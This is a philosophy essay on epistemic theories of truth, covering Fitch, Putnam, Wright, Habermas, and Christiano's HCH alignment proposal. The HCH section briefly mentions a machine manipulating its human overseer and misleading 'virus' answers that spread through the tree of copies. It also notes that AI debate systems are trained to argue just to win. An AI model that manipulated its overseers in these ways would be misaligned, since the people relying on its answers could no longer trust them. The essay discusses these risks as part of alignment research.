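The conclusion is that if all truths are knowable, all truths are known. This surprises even people who don't think all truths are knowable, because what we could find out seems clearly different from what we will find out.

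An epistemic theorist who no longer assumes that every claim is true or false can question the last step by also rejecting the rule that two negations cancel out. She then has to say only that if the number of grains is even, it is not the case that nobody will ever know it. This claim is weaker, but it is hardly more believable once the salt is in the pan.

In his own reply, Dabay treats inquiry as infinite. He counts a belief as knowledge only if it is ideally justified, meaning that no further evidence could make it better supported. More evidence could always arrive for almost anything we learn from experience, so ideal justification lies infinitely far in the future and actual inquirers never reach it. Dabay then replaces the principle that all truths are knowable with the weaker one that all truths are justifiable. Fitch's argument fails at step 3 under this weaker principle, because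 people can be justified in believing something false.

A serious drawback of this view is that hardly anyone knows anything, at least about matters of experience. Dabay accepts this, but says inquirers can still hope their beliefs become more likely to be true as the evidence grows. He thinks Fitch's conclusion is not paradoxical for an imaginary inquirer who had completed an infinite inquiry, since we would expect her to know every truth.

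I don't think this rescues Putnam's theory. The weaker principle implies that someone could be justified in believing both that the number of grains is even and that nobody will ever be justified in believing it is. This isn't formally contradictory, but she could believe both only by overlooking her own justification. People can also justify falsehoods, so we can't tell which claims are true from what people can justify. Putnam's good conditions were meant to guarantee true beliefs, and if they do, the problem about the salt returns.

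### Wright's repair

Wright thinks the fault lies in how the theory is worded, and he shows this with an example unrelated to Putnam. We might try to define omniscience by saying that P is true if and only if an omniscient being would believe P if there were one. But if P is "there is an omniscient being", Plantinga's five steps prove that there is one. An atheist can accept the definition of omniscience without having to accept that proof.

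The correct way to express the point is that if there were an omniscient being, then P would be true if and only if that being believed it. This concerns only what would be true if the being existed. Wright proposes the same change to the theory of truth:

> Provisional biconditional: If people judged P under good enough conditions, then P would be true if and only if they believed it.

In the provisional biconditional, "if and only if" is inside the conditional rather than outside it. The biconditional therefore covers only what would be true when people are judging P under good conditions, and leaves open what is true when they are not.

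This removes Plantinga's problem. If conditions were ideal, then "conditions are ideal" would be true if and only if people believed it, but we can't infer from this whether conditions are ideal now. It also no longer follows that a universe containing only gas has thinkers somewhere in it.

The claim that conditions will never be ideal also fits. It can be true as things are, but if conditions became ideal, it would be false and people would not believe it, so truth and belief would agree. Similarly, the claim that the study is dark can be true while the light is off, but with the light on, it would be false and the visitor would reject it.

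Suppose someone judges the combined claim about the salt under good conditions, which means she counts the grains and keeps track of what she comes to believe. If the number is even, she will believe that it is, so the second half of the claim, that nobody ever will believe this, is false. If the number is odd, the first half is false. Either way the combined claim is false, and she doesn't believe it. So the provisional biconditional holds, even though the claim is true as long as nobody counts.

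The repair also preserves what Putnam originally wanted. If people judged a perfect theory under conditions that made its merits plain, they would accept it, and the provisional biconditional implies that they would be right. Wright argues that Putnam could have adopted this view from the start without weakening his case against the metaphysical realists.

The provisional biconditional does not cover claims that nobody ever judges under good conditions. If nobody counts the grains, it is consistent with their number being even and with its being odd, and it does not specify what would make the number either one. Wright accepts that the biconditional is not an analysis of truth. He calls it a constraint on truth, which is much weaker than a theory on which being true consists in being accepted.

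A defender might try to extend the provisional biconditional to the unvisited study. If someone looked, there would be a chair if and only if she believed there was. Looking doesn't add or remove chairs, so there is a chair there now if and only if she would believe so on looking. The argument is sensible and recovers the Putnamian biconditional for most ordinary claims. But it relies on the extra premise that the chair is there, or not there, regardless of whether anyone looks, which the provisional biconditional doesn't supply.

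### Saying what the conditions are

All three biconditionals depend on what "good enough conditions" means. If it means "whatever it takes to be right about P", they are trivial, and so is the general schema. But if it means something definite, such as Putnam's conditions on lighting, eyesight and sobriety, people who meet those conditions may still be wrong about P.

Suppose the visitor meets every condition on the list and sees what looks like a chair but is a flat picture, painted to look solid from the doorway. We can add that she must walk around it and touch it. The object might still be a chair-shaped sculpture that would collapse if anyone sat down, and people may disagree about whether that is a chair. However many conditions we add, nothing guarantees that the list excludes every error. Adding "and nothing else misleads her" would exclude them all, but only because that condition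 requires her to be right.

Wright answers that nobody has to be able to produce the complete list. He thinks it is part of the concept of truth that every claim has one. He admits that this is vague, but he thinks our ordinary idea of visibility is vague in the same way and that we manage well enough with it.

This makes the proposal very hard to test. Whenever someone finds an error that the current list allows, a defender can say that the complete list would have excluded it. We may accept this for claims about chairs, because we can see how a longer look would catch each mistake. But a theory about the whole universe has no equivalent of walking round the chair, and it is much less clear that a complete list exists.

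The philosopher Timothy Williamson also objected to Wright that an ability can sometimes fail, even under perfect conditions. A skilled cyclist may occasionally fall off her bicycle on a clear road for no reason anyone can find. Similarly, an observer with good eyes in good light might now and then form a false belief. If the basic laws governing her brain are statistical, there may be no further condition that would prevent this.

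Wright replies that in that case the biconditionals should all be statistical. On a moderate version, people's beliefs under good conditions usually match the facts, and repeated trials would settle on one verdict. This accounts for random lapses, which would show up as isolated disagreements. It doesn't protect against an error that all well-placed observers share, because repeating the trial would repeat the error. And if we can say only that beliefs formed under good conditions are usually true, good conditions no longer guarantee that any particular belief is true.

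### Putnam's return to realism

In about 1990, according to Button, Putnam gave up the idea that truth is idealized warrant, though he kept much else from the same period. He still thought, for instance, that there is no single privileged use of words like "object", and he never went back to metaphysical realism. In his Dewey Lectures, published in 1994, he defended what he called the natural realism of the common man. In another piece from that year, which Shields quotes in *Truth from the Agent Point of View*, he wrote that truth "genuinely depends on what is distant".

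One of Putnam's later objections to the theory concerned what it takes to understand it. Suppose that understanding a claim is just being able to tell how well justified it is. Whatever justifies believing that there is a chair in the study also justifies believing that people would be justified in accepting this under good conditions. The second claim then adds nothing to the first, so there is no point in using it to explain truth. If understanding the second claim takes more than the ability to tell how well justified it is, Putnam thought he would be back with the metaphysical realism he had wanted to avoid. Button thinks this objection is unfair to the earlier theory, because Putnam had always held that language is social, so one person's ability to assess the evidence should not settle what a claim means.

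In the Dewey Lectures, Putnam says that if Lizzie Borden killed her parents, the claim that she did is true simply because she killed them. He sees nothing mysterious in understanding a claim we can't verify, because we can conceive of how things were even when we can't check. Some killers escape detection, and nobody ever supposed that we could recognize all of them.

Wright argues that this is consistent with Putnam's earlier view, despite appearances, because that view already allowed for such cases. A witness in the house, or Lizzie herself, would have been well placed to judge whether Lizzie Borden did it, and would have believed that she did if and only if she had. The Putnamian biconditional concerns what people would believe if they were well placed, and there may be no way for us to become well placed today.

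One might object that moving the judge changes the claim, since a witness would have said "she is killing them" and we say "she killed them". Wright answers with another example. If you tell me that someone is standing behind me and I turn round to check, the person is no longer behind me. I have still checked what you said, though I would now have to put it differently.

Wright distinguishes two ways in which a truth might be out of reach. In the first, we are in the wrong place, live at the wrong time or lack the necessary intelligence, but someone otherwise like us could have discovered it. Wright considers this harmless and a matter of common sense. In the second, no thinker could discover the truth from any position. He calls it malign to suppose that there are such truths, because that is what metaphysical realists believe. Putnam replied in *When "Evidence Transcendence" Is Not Malign*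 (2001), and his later essays include an argument that challenges Wright's distinction.

The argument concerns the claim that there are no intelligent extraterrestrials, which Putnam had already mentioned in the Dewey Lectures. Suppose our best theory implies that the part of the universe that might contain intelligent life is finite, but that no single place could ever receive signals from all of it. Suppose the theory also implies that there is very probably intelligent life somewhere else. There could still be none, and then we would have excellent warrant for the false belief that there is some, much like the judge who has seen the record of the bent coin but not the toss. Button considers this a good reason for giving up the earlier theory, partly because it draws only on physics and probability and needs no metaphysical picture of the world.

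Wright discussed the example before that argument appeared in the collection. He says that well-placed judges would be those who understood how intelligent life arises and how matter is distributed, and that they would take the correct view. Anyone who denies this must hold either that no theory of the subject could be good enough or that even an ideal theory could be false. Wright thinks both positions bring back the barrier.

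He seems to be asking for more than the example allows. If there is no intelligent life elsewhere, observers scattered through the universe could each establish that there was none near them, but they could never combine their reports. Nobody would have made a mistake, and no region would be hidden from every observer. The Lizzie Borden case is different because one person in the right room could have seen what happened.

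## Wright and Habermas: lasting warrant and ideal consensus

Wright's provisional biconditional limits what truth can be without saying what it consists in. He had already made the bolder suggestion in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992) that, for some subjects, truth may consist in warrant that lasts. Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher and social theorist, had argued in 1973 that a claim is true if everyone would agree to it in a discussion where only arguments carried weight. Neither relies on a single state in which inquiry has settled everything.

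### Warrant that lasts

Wright's term for lasting warrant is superassertibility. A claim is superassertible if an investigator could, in the actual world, reach a state of information that justifies accepting it, and if that justification would survive any amount of further relevant information. Hoffmann, in *Truth, Superassertability, and Conceivability*, quotes a fuller wording, which also requires the warrant to survive "arbitrarily close scrutiny of its pedigree". So a claim is not superassertible if re-examining the existing evidence would expose a mistake, even if no new evidence ever turns up.

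Suppose a tourist reads on a museum's website that it's open on Mondays. She then picks up a leaflet that says it's closed on Mondays, and loses her warrant for believing the website. When a guard tells her that the leaflet is last year's, she regains her warrant. Her first warrant didn't last, but the claim that the museum is open on Mondays may still be superassertible, because only some attainable warrant has to last. With all three pieces of evidence, perhaps nothing else she could learn would remove her warrant. She can't be certain of this, but the evidence that the museum is open on Mondays is also evidence that her warrant will last.

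For Wright, each truth needs some state of information that supports it for good, but no single state has to support all truths, so he doesn't need a final state of inquiry. Someone who divides 97 by 2, 3, 5 and 7 gets a remainder each time, and she can stop there because 11 times 11 is more than 97. Her warrant for believing that 97 is prime will last whatever else she learns, and she can get it without knowing any chemistry, just as a chemist can get lasting warrant for a claim about salts without having heard of prime numbers. Wright also doesn't need a list of ideal conditions like Putnam's, since he uses only the ordinary idea of justification and asks how it would hold up as information grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he thinks superassertibility expresses what pragmatists wanted as well as any other candidate does, although he doesn't call himself a pragmatist.

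### Where lasting warrant can serve as truth

Wright collects the principles that anyone who understands the word "true" would accept, which he calls platitudes, and asks whether some other concept obeys them all. One platitude is that to assert a claim is to present it as true. Another is that a claim may be justified without being true. If superassertibility obeys all the platitudes in a given subject, Wright thinks we may take truth in that subject to consist in superassertibility, though he doesn't claim that "true" means "superassertible". Truth may consist in something else in other subjects. In arithmetic, he suggests that it might consist in fitting with the standard axioms.

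Ordinary warrant fails this test. If P is not true, then not-P is true, but before anyone has looked for evidence, people have no warrant for either P or not-P. James Van Cleve argued that superassertibility inherits the problem. Wright (1996) sets out Van Cleve's reasoning in *Response to Commentators*. A superassertible claim has warrant, so a claim without warrant isn't superassertible. If not-P were superassertible whenever P was not, then people would have warrant for not-P whenever they lacked warrant for P, which is false. The first premise is weak because the definition requires only that someone could obtain warrant, so a claim can be superassertible today even if nobody has warrant for it today.

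Wright argues that superassertibility behaves as truth should in any subject that meets three conditions:

1. We can tell, just from the nature of the subject, that every truth in it is knowable.
2. The evidence stays available forever to any suitable investigator, and getting one piece never costs her the chance of getting another.
3. Nobody knows a claim if she could go on believing it only by disregarding the balance of the available evidence.

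Suppose that in such a subject P is superassertible but false. By the first condition, someone could know that P is false. By the second, she could also obtain the lasting warrant for P. No further information overturns that warrant, so her evidence as a whole would favour P. She would then believe that P is false against her evidence, so by the third condition she wouldn't know that P is false after all.

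Suppose P is true but not superassertible. Every warrant for P can then be overturned, so anyone who claimed to know P would eventually lose the argument to an agnostic who was resourceful enough. By the third condition nobody could know P, and by the first condition P would not be true. Both suppositions lead to a contradiction, so in these subjects P is superassertible if and only if P.

A realist will object that the first condition assumes what she denies. The objection is fair if the argument is used against realism, but Wright offers it only for subjects where truth depends on available evidence anyway. He thinks pure mathematics and questions of moral and aesthetic principle may qualify if we idealize people's abilities only modestly. Claims about distant places and times would qualify, if at all, only under elaborate idealizations such as time travel, which he suspects may not make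 sense.

The bent coin shows why he is cautious about the past. Suppose it lands heads, but this time someone melts it down before anyone looks. The record of its earlier tosses, nearly all tails, is then the best evidence anyone will ever have. The warrant for "tails" would survive all the information anyone could still gather, so "tails" is superassertible from then on, even though it is false. The second condition excludes this case because the chance to look at the coin didn't last.

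Hoffmann objects that some truths could never have warrant. A black hole in our galaxy contains a certain amount of a certain type of matter, but nothing can escape from it, so we can't find out how much or which type. His other example, that nobody can measure a quantum particle's position and momentum exactly at the same time, is less convincing because many physicists would deny that the particle has exact values for both at once. The black hole is a good counterexample to the view Hoffmann attacks, that truth is superassertibility in every subject. Wright can answer that truth about black holes consists in something else.

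*Anti-realist truth and concepts of superassertibility* (Edwards 1996) raises a problem that restricting the subject doesn't remove. Many tests can give wrong results even under ideal conditions. If a test can err on any occasion, a long enough run of errors could overturn whatever warrant it had given us, so no result of the test would survive *all* further information. A defender might count only the results that further tests would in fact give, but where a test involves chance, there may be no fact about the result it would have given if someone had run it again.

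### The portrait and the two tests

Wright's second condition also implies that separate bodies of evidence can always be combined. Otherwise, different people could have lasting warrant for opposite conclusions.

In *Truth as an Epistemic Ideal*, Nolt (2008) criticizes all theories on which a claim is true if and only if human inquirers could obtain fixed warrant for it under ideal conditions. He attributes versions of this idea to Peirce, William James, Putnam and Wright. He models inquiry with the semantics that Saul Kripke developed for intuitionistic logic. Intuitionists began as mathematicians who would assert a statement only if they could prove it, so their logic suits anyone who ties truth to evidence. Nolt considers two notions of fixed warrant plausible but finds difficulties with both. He concludes that "truth" defined by either of them is "distressingly dependent" on how we conceive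 of ideal inquiry, and perhaps also on our standards of warrant.

A Kripke model consists of states of evidence, together with a record of which states can follow which. Shores (2017), in a summary of Nolt's textbook *Logics*, quotes the rules for such models. Two of them are enough for a small example:

- If a state confirms P, so does every state that can follow it.
- A state confirms not-P if and only if P is confirmed neither there nor in any state that can follow.

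People can lose ordinary warrant, so "confirms" here must mean having warrant they will never lose. The second rule follows mathematical practice, in which a proof that nobody can prove P counts as a proof of not-P. Wright recommends treating negation similarly in any subject where truth depends on evidence, and accepts that this would change how people ordinarily think and speak.

Let P be the claim that a certain master painted a certain portrait. One team of experts could dissolve the varnish to look for his signature, but the solvent would ruin the chalk drawing under the paint. Another team could scrape off the paint to examine the drawing, but this would destroy the signature. The first team would find the signature and accept P, while the second would find a drawing in a pupil's style and accept not-P. Whichever team went ahead would destroy the only evidence that could have changed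 its mind.

The model has three states. In the starting state, nobody has tested anything. The second state comes after the signature test and confirms P. The third comes after the drawing test and confirms not-P, since P is not confirmed there and never will be. The starting state doesn't confirm P, because nobody has any evidence yet, and it doesn't confirm not-P, because a state that confirms P can still follow it.

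Suppose a claim is true if *some* line of inquiry leads to lasting warrant for it. This is the natural reading of Wright's definition, which is about what someone could arrive at. Then P and not-P are both true. Suppose instead that *every* line of inquiry has to lead there. Then neither is true, which also ends in contradiction, even though this reading seems more cautious. "P is true" is trivially equivalent to P, so if P is not true, then not-P. Likewise, if not-P is not true, then it is not the case that not-P.

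We can avoid the contradiction by deciding that only one of the tests belongs to ideal inquiry, but then our decision determines who painted the portrait:

| Tests that count as ideal inquiry | True if some line gives lasting warrant | True if every line does |
|---|---|---|
| Both | P and not-P | Neither |
| Signature test only | P | P |
| Drawing test only | Not-P | Not-P |

Someone may say that ideal inquirers would have a scanner that could read both layers without damaging either, and that they might then conclude either that the master had signed his pupil's work or that he had painted over his pupil's drawing. A realist agrees that the scanner would help them find out who painted the portrait. But whoever painted it finished centuries ago, and the theory under discussion makes the answer depend on what equipment we let ideal inquirers have.

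The standard of warrant matters too. Suppose we decide that a signature isn't good enough evidence, because masters often signed their pupils' pictures. Then no state confirms P. By the second rule, every state confirms not-P, including the starting state and the one in which a team has just uncovered the master's signature. We have established not-P before anyone has run a test, just by adopting a stricter standard for P.

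This last result comes from reading "not" as "nobody could ever confirm that". Nolt points out that on this reading, the negation of a claim can be true even though nobody could refute the claim. For instance, it would be true of every number that Caesar didn't sneeze that many times on the day he crossed the Rubicon. Nolt finds that reading "not" as actual refutation also has unacceptable consequences. One difficulty is that nobody can confirm or refute the claim that Caesar sneezed three times, so neither it nor its negation would be true, and we could no longer infer not-P from the fact that P is not true.

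Wright's second condition keeps the portrait from being a counterexample to his theory. If evidence can always be combined, the team that has seen the signature can still go on to see the drawing. Some state could then follow both tests, and by the first rule it would have to confirm both P and not-P. The second rule forbids this, so the two teams could never have had lasting warrant for opposite conclusions. The portrait is a counterexample only to theories meant to cover every subject, including the past.

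But Wright still has to show that evidence can always be combined in the subjects he recommends. This is plausible in mathematics, because reading one proof doesn't destroy another, but less clear in aesthetics. A reader can judge at first hand whether a detective story's ending is surprising only before she knows it, and she can't judge whether the author planted the clues fairly until afterwards. Wright allows for such cases by saying that a suitable investigator may need "a certain innocence". That keeps the evidence available to other readers, but it's hard to see how one reader could always gather all of it if gathering some makes her unsuitable for the rest.

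### Agreement by argument alone

Habermas's essay *Wahrheitstheorien* ("Theories of Truth", 1973) starts from what people do when they assert something. Someone who says that a river is safe to swim in takes on an obligation to defend that claim if anyone challenges it. If someone does, the two can set everything else aside and consider only whether there are good arguments for the claim. Habermas called this kind of discussion discourse. He held that a claim is true if everyone who could join such a discussion would agree to it. In the general schema, the evaluator E is everyone who could take part, and the conditions C are mostly rules for their conversation.

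People also agree because they are frightened or deceived, so Habermas counted only agreement that arguments had brought about. This raised the question of how anyone could tell. If people had to settle it by reaching a further agreement, the same question would arise about that one. Habermas tried to stop the regress by describing a conversation whose form leaves nothing except argument to produce agreement. He called it the ideal speech situation, and set four conditions for it:

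1. Everyone who might take part has an equal chance to speak, so that anyone can open a discussion and keep it going with questions and replies.
2. Everyone has an equal chance to offer interpretations, claims and explanations and to challenge those of others, so that in the long run no assumption escapes criticism.
3. Everyone has an equal chance to express their attitudes, feelings and intentions, so that the participants are honest with each other and with themselves.
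4. Everyone has an equal chance to give orders and refuse them, to make promises and to hold others to account, so that no rule binds some people and exempts others.

The last two conditions concern how people live as well as how they debate. Suppose a town is discussing whether the river is safe, and one participant is a chemist at the dye factory upstream. She may have as much speaking time as anyone, but if her employer can dismiss her for what she says, the others can learn nothing from her silence about the factory. The third condition also rules out arguing just to win, which is what the two systems in an AI debate are trained to do. Habermas added that participants must be free to question how someone first framed the problem. If the town's definition of "safe" mentions only bacteria, anyone may object that it should also cover dyes.

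Habermas knew that actual discussions fall short of this. People run out of time, and some who have something to say are absent. But he thought that anyone who argues seriously has to assume the discussion comes close enough, since there is little point in giving reasons if you believe threats will decide the matter.

These conditions remove many causes of bad agreement, but they don't supply evidence. The townspeople might meet all four and still agree that the river is safe when it contains a poison that none of their instruments can detect. Habermas could reply that the discussion is never closed, and that someone with a better instrument may reopen it. Truth would then depend on what people would agree on if the discussion went on without limit. Like Peirce, he would have to explain why such a discussion would lead to one opinion. He would also have to explain how it could recover evidence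 that no longer exists, since the two teams of experts couldn't recover the chalk drawing however long they talked under perfect conditions.

The philosopher Albrecht Wellmer made a related objection. People who accept a conclusion after a fair discussion do so because the reasons convinced them. Everyone else's agreement is not a further reason of the same kind, and if the shared reasons were misleading, the whole group is wrong.

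### Truth without consensus, rightness with it

In *Truth and Justification* (1999), Habermas gave up the consensus theory for factual claims, partly in response to criticism from Wellmer and Cristina Lafont. He accepted that a claim could hold up in the best discussion people can conduct and still be false. Idealizing the discussion further didn't solve the problem, because conditions demanding enough to guarantee truth no longer describe anything people do when they argue. He now held that well-informed people would agree on a true factual claim because it is true, and that their agreement doesn't make it true.

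Habermas replaced the theory with an account of how people use the idea of truth. Someone who walks across a bridge relies on it being sound, and doesn't treat its soundness as the current result of a debate. If the bridge sways, she starts to doubt it, and she and others may look for arguments on both sides. Once they run out of serious objections, they go back to walking across it. Arguments are still the only way to settle such a doubt, but he thought that both walking and arguing presuppose a world that is the same for everyone and doesn't depend on how anyone describes it. This makes him a realist about factual truth.

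Habermas kept an epistemic account of moral rightness. He held that a moral norm is valid if everyone it affects could accept it in a rational discussion, after considering how it would affect each person's interests if people generally followed it. For him, moral rightness is nothing more than this ideally justified acceptance. He treated truth differently because he thought moral claims, unlike claims about whether a bridge is stable, don't describe a world that exists independently of us and can prove us wrong. For morality, he replaced that world with the ideal of a community that includes everyone on equal terms, which people have to bring about themselves.

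Suppose everyone in a village rationing water during a drought agrees that the reservoir holds enough for forty days. They may be wrong because the gauge has stuck. They also agree that each household should get the same amount per person. Habermas thinks that if everyone affected would accept that rule in an ideal discussion, there is no further fact about its rightness that they could have missed.

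But the villagers' discussion about the rule depends on the gauge. If they knew there was water for only ten days, they might decide to supply the sick first. We can't say which rule they would accept under ideal conditions until we decide whether those conditions include knowing the true water level. The conditions surely should include it, but on Habermas's later view agreement can't determine the water level. His account of rightness therefore relies on truths of a kind he no longer explains by consensus.

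A moral version of the portrait example also poses a problem for the account. Suppose the villagers would come to value equal shares most if they heard the case for equality first, but would come to value need most if they heard from the sick first. Both discussions include everyone and follow all the rules of discourse, and nobody has destroyed any evidence. But if the first argument permanently changes how much weight people give the second, the two discussions end in agreement on different rules. Habermas can say that such people are not yet fully rational, since they should be able to reconsider the first argument in light of the second. He then needs an independent account of how much weight each argument deserves, and a moral realist will say that those weights are what determine which rule is right.

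## HCH: the answer of a person who can consult copies of themselves

HCH is the answer one person would give with the help of copies of himself, whereas Habermas asked what everyone would agree on after talking together. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed it in January 2016, and *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018) reprints his description. He imagines a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. The name stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", so it also contains itself.

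### Considered judgment

HCH grew out of an idea in Christiano's *Implementing our considered judgment*. He wanted a function that returns the "right" answer to any question, so that a machine could use it to decide what to do. Suppose a person receives a question and has a few days to answer it. She can reason, write programs, talk to friends and run experiments. She can also ask an oracle any other question and immediately get her own considered judgment about it. Her considered judgment about a question is whatever she would write down at the end of this process.

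The definition is circular, but Christiano turns it into an equation. Let J be the function that gives the oracle's answers, and R[J] the function that gives the person's answers after her few days with that oracle. She can consult J as often as she likes, so R[J] should be at least as good as J. If J is a fixed point, meaning R[J] = J, further reflection changes none of the answers, and J gives her considered judgment.

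Christiano uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that a fixed point always exists if J may be random. Without randomness, there may be none. Suppose the person is asked "Will the oracle answer no to this question?", and she consults the oracle and then answers correctly. If it says yes she says no, and if it says no she says yes, so no definite answer from the oracle can match hers. But if the oracle says yes with probability p, she says yes with probability 1 − p, and the two are equal when p is 1/2.

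### Down the tree and back

Suppose someone asks Hugh how many whole numbers from 0 to 999 have a square that ends in 444. Hugh has time to ask ten questions and combine the replies. He writes every number with three digits, so that 38 becomes 038, and asks ten copies to count the suitable numbers beginning with 0, with 1, and so on up to 9. Each of these copies asks ten more about the second digit, and each of those asks ten about the third. The copies at the bottom each check one number and consult nobody. Counting Hugh, there are 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 copies.

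The copy given 462 squares it, gets 213,444 and replies "one". The copy given 463 gets 214,369 and replies "none". The copy responsible for numbers beginning with 46 adds up ten replies and reports one, and so does the copy responsible for numbers beginning with 4. Hugh hears "one" from the copies for 0, 4, 5 and 9 and "none" from the other six, so he answers that there are four. The numbers are 38, 462, 538 and 962, but neither Hugh nor any copy has seen all of them.

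This works because each copy passes on smaller questions than the one he received. If Hugh just repeated his question to the machine, every copy would do the same and nobody would do any work. In a comment on Christiano's post, Vaniver describes how a tree of copies might prove a mathematical conjecture. Hugh can't prove it, but sees that he could if he had three simpler results, so he asks for a proof of each. The copies who receive these requests may in turn need even simpler results. Copies in different branches can't talk to each other, so they might prove the same result thousands of times.

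Another commenter asked what a tree could do if it had ten levels and each copy had ten consultations and a day to think. Counting Hugh as the top level, that tree would have 1,111,111,111 copies, who would together do about three million years of work. Christiano guessed that such a tree might be roughly enough to go from knowing no calculus to general relativity, though he noted that most people are less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. A copy who spends his day learning some calculus can pass on only what he can write in his answer, and whoever reads it also has only one day.

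### Strong HCH and the buildable versions

Christiano's guess assumed that the copies could use pointers, a feature of a later version called strong HCH. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research organization that worked on breaking up questions in this way, describes a pointer as a label for information that a copy can pass on without reading. If Hugh is multiplying 351 by 5,019, he might ask a copy for 300 times the second number but hide that number behind a label. The copy can ask someone else for 3 times the labelled number and put two zeros after the result, without learning the number. Pointers also let a tree work on a book or a list of a million items that no single copy has time to read.

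Strong HCH also allows follow-up questions. In the original version, if Hugh wants to know *which* number beginning with 4 has the right kind of square, he has to ask a new copy, who has to start over. In strong HCH he can ask the copy who did the counting.

Nobody can build a perfect imitation of Hugh, so Christiano describes several versions that use something less:

- A predictor estimates what a person would say after consulting that same predictor.
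- A reinforcement learner looks for the answer that a person would rate highest after consulting that same learner.
- A market produces a forecast of what a person will say after consulting that same market.

Christiano stresses that the predictor version differs from a prediction of HCH. Developers can let a real person consult the predictor, write down her answer and train the predictor on it, but nobody can observe HCH to correct a prediction of it. For the same reason, a learner that seeks a high rating from a person it has helped differs from one that seeks a high rating from HCH. In another version of his text, *humans consulting hch*, he says the learner that seeks HCH's rating seems much more likely to choose good actions, but nobody can supply the ratings to train it.

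The approximation gap can be wide even if the predictor makes few mistakes in training. *Implementing our considered judgment* describes a scheme in which the predictor answers 99% of questions alone. For the other 1%, a person works out an answer with the predictor's help, and that answer becomes training data. If developers choose the training questions at random from all possible files, nearly all of them will be gibberish. A predictor could then answer 99.999% of them correctly and still get every question that makes sense wrong. Christiano proposes having the predictor generate training questions like the ones people ask it while they work out answers to other questions.

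These versions also can't be more capable than the predictor, learner or market they use, and may be less capable. Christiano thinks the learner version can probably match its underlying algorithm and the other two probably can't. He sees a conflict between capability and safety. If Hugh refuses to read more than one line from the machine, he is hard to manipulate but can't learn much from it.

### What Christiano claims for HCH

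Christiano calls HCH the best way he has, for now, to precisely specify "a human's enlightened judgment", but adds that it has plenty of problems. In the other version, he calls it "a pretty problematic model". He doesn't claim that HCH would always be right, let alone that truth is whatever HCH would say. He introduces considered judgment as a way to find the right answer, which sounds more like a theory of truth, but he says in the same passage that it is far from clear what the right answer is and that he would settle for a very good one.

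Adam Shimi distinguishes three readings of HCH, which raise different questions. In one, HCH is a philosophical abstraction meant to make the vague idea of enlightened judgment precise. Nobody has any fully enlightened judgments to compare it with, so Shimi suggests asking whether it is simple and whether it fits our firmest intuitions. Two such intuitions are that an enlightened judgment draws on many perspectives and that it doesn't change without new information.

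Shimi also describes HCH as an intermediate alignment scheme, which gives developers a definite target to approximate without specifying what to build. People who read HCH this way assume that its answers are the ones we want, and ask how closely a real system could match them and what that would require.

Finally, HCH can serve as a model of computation, in which Hugh is just a component that turns inputs into outputs. Ought points out that, with pointers, a tree of such components can solve any problem a computer can, because each copy could carry out one step of a program. But if Hugh's copies spend their time following a program's instructions, the result depends very little on his judgment. So this computational power doesn't show that HCH captures what he would think if he were wiser.

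An epistemic theory of truth would need HCH to succeed as an abstraction, and in a stronger sense than Shimi requires. We can put it into the general schema:

> P is true if and only if HCH would answer yes to P.

We have to assume that Hugh sincerely answers the question he is asked. Otherwise, a well-meaning Hugh might say whatever he thought would do the most good, or ignore a question about chess to explain how to cure a disease. Even with that assumption, the biconditional isn't yet specific enough to make any claim true or false.

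### Which person?

Rafael Harth, another commenter on Christiano's post, points out that HCH is a family of procedures, because someone has to choose the person and how long each copy has to think. Christiano had already discussed the case of a 4-year-old in *Implementing our considered judgment*. He thought her considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than her first reaction, and that she would play terrible chess however many copies she consulted. An adult with only a few seconds per question would do badly too.

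Suppose the 4-year-old's tree outputs that a country can make everyone rich by printing more money, and an economist's tree outputs that it can't. A theorist who allows either of them to be Hugh has to call the claim both true and false. If she chooses the economist, she needs a reason, and "economists are more often right about money" relies on a notion of being right that doesn't come from HCH.

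Christiano hopes that the choice of person matters less above a certain level of ability. An adult knows to ask questions like "How should I approach this?", which a 4-year-old wouldn't think of, and can use the replies if given a few days. In chess, an adult can go through the possible moves and ask the copies who wins from each resulting position. If they answer correctly, so does he, and because every game ends, the chain of questions eventually reaches positions that he can judge by looking. So there may be a threshold of ability beyond which anyone with enough copies could play perfectly.

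If there were such a threshold, the choice of person wouldn't matter for chess, and perhaps not for mathematics. It would still matter for claims that depend on what someone happens to know. Hugh remembers what he had for breakfast, but no number of copies of the economist could work it out by thinking. Christiano says that even if there is no threshold, our considered judgment is probably much wiser than we are. This is a good reason to train a system towards that judgment, though it could still be wrong.

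### Which solution?

HCH may not be unique even once Hugh is chosen. Suppose that position A in a chess game can lead only to position B, and B only back to A. The game is a draw. But if Hugh doesn't notice the loop, he will answer the question "Does White win from A?" by asking a copy about B, and that copy will ask another about A. If HCH says yes to both questions, every copy correctly reports what he heard from the next one. The same holds if HCH says no to both. The claim that White wins is therefore true on one solution and false on the other, and the definition of HCH doesn't favour either solution.

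*Implementing our considered judgment* describes a much stranger solution, a virus, which is an answer that makes anyone who reads it repeat it in response to whatever question he is working on. If the machine replies to everything with the virus, Hugh will too, so the machine will have imitated him perfectly. Christiano thinks this case is unlikely because Hugh can answer some questions without consulting anyone. He is more concerned about milder cases, in which a misleading answer spreads through a network of related questions.

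When a commenter on Christiano's later post raised the same problem, he agreed that there can be a class of solutions if the questions are not well-founded, meaning that a chain of them can go on forever without reaching one that somebody answers alone. He added that if a bad solution exists, developers have to work to rule it out and shouldn't expect their method to avoid it automatically.

The count of squares has only one solution, because the copies at the bottom consult nobody and their answers determine all the others. Ought discusses a rule that would make every tree like this, which gives each copy a budget of consultations and lets him pass on only part of it. The answer may then depend on the budget. If the top copy says yes with a budget of a thousand, no with a million and yes again with a billion, it is unclear what HCH would answer. A theorist could call a claim true if the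 answer stays at yes once the budget is large enough, but like Peirce, she needs a reason to expect answers to settle.

Answers can also stop changing while they are still wrong. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano worries that a society working out what it values could go down a bad path. Its people would be happy with where they were, and nobody outside would tell them to try again. Peirce relied on the world to correct a mistaken consensus, but whether anything could correct HCH depends on what evidence reaches it.

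### Thinking without looking

Considered judgment allows experiments. Christiano holds the person's surroundings fixed, so the same few days start over for each question. This would solve the problem of the scroll and its seal. The person could unroll the scroll in one run of those days, test the seal in another, and then ask the oracle for both results. Real investigators can't do this, and neither can a predictor. A predictor with no information about the text or the residue can only guess what the person would have found.

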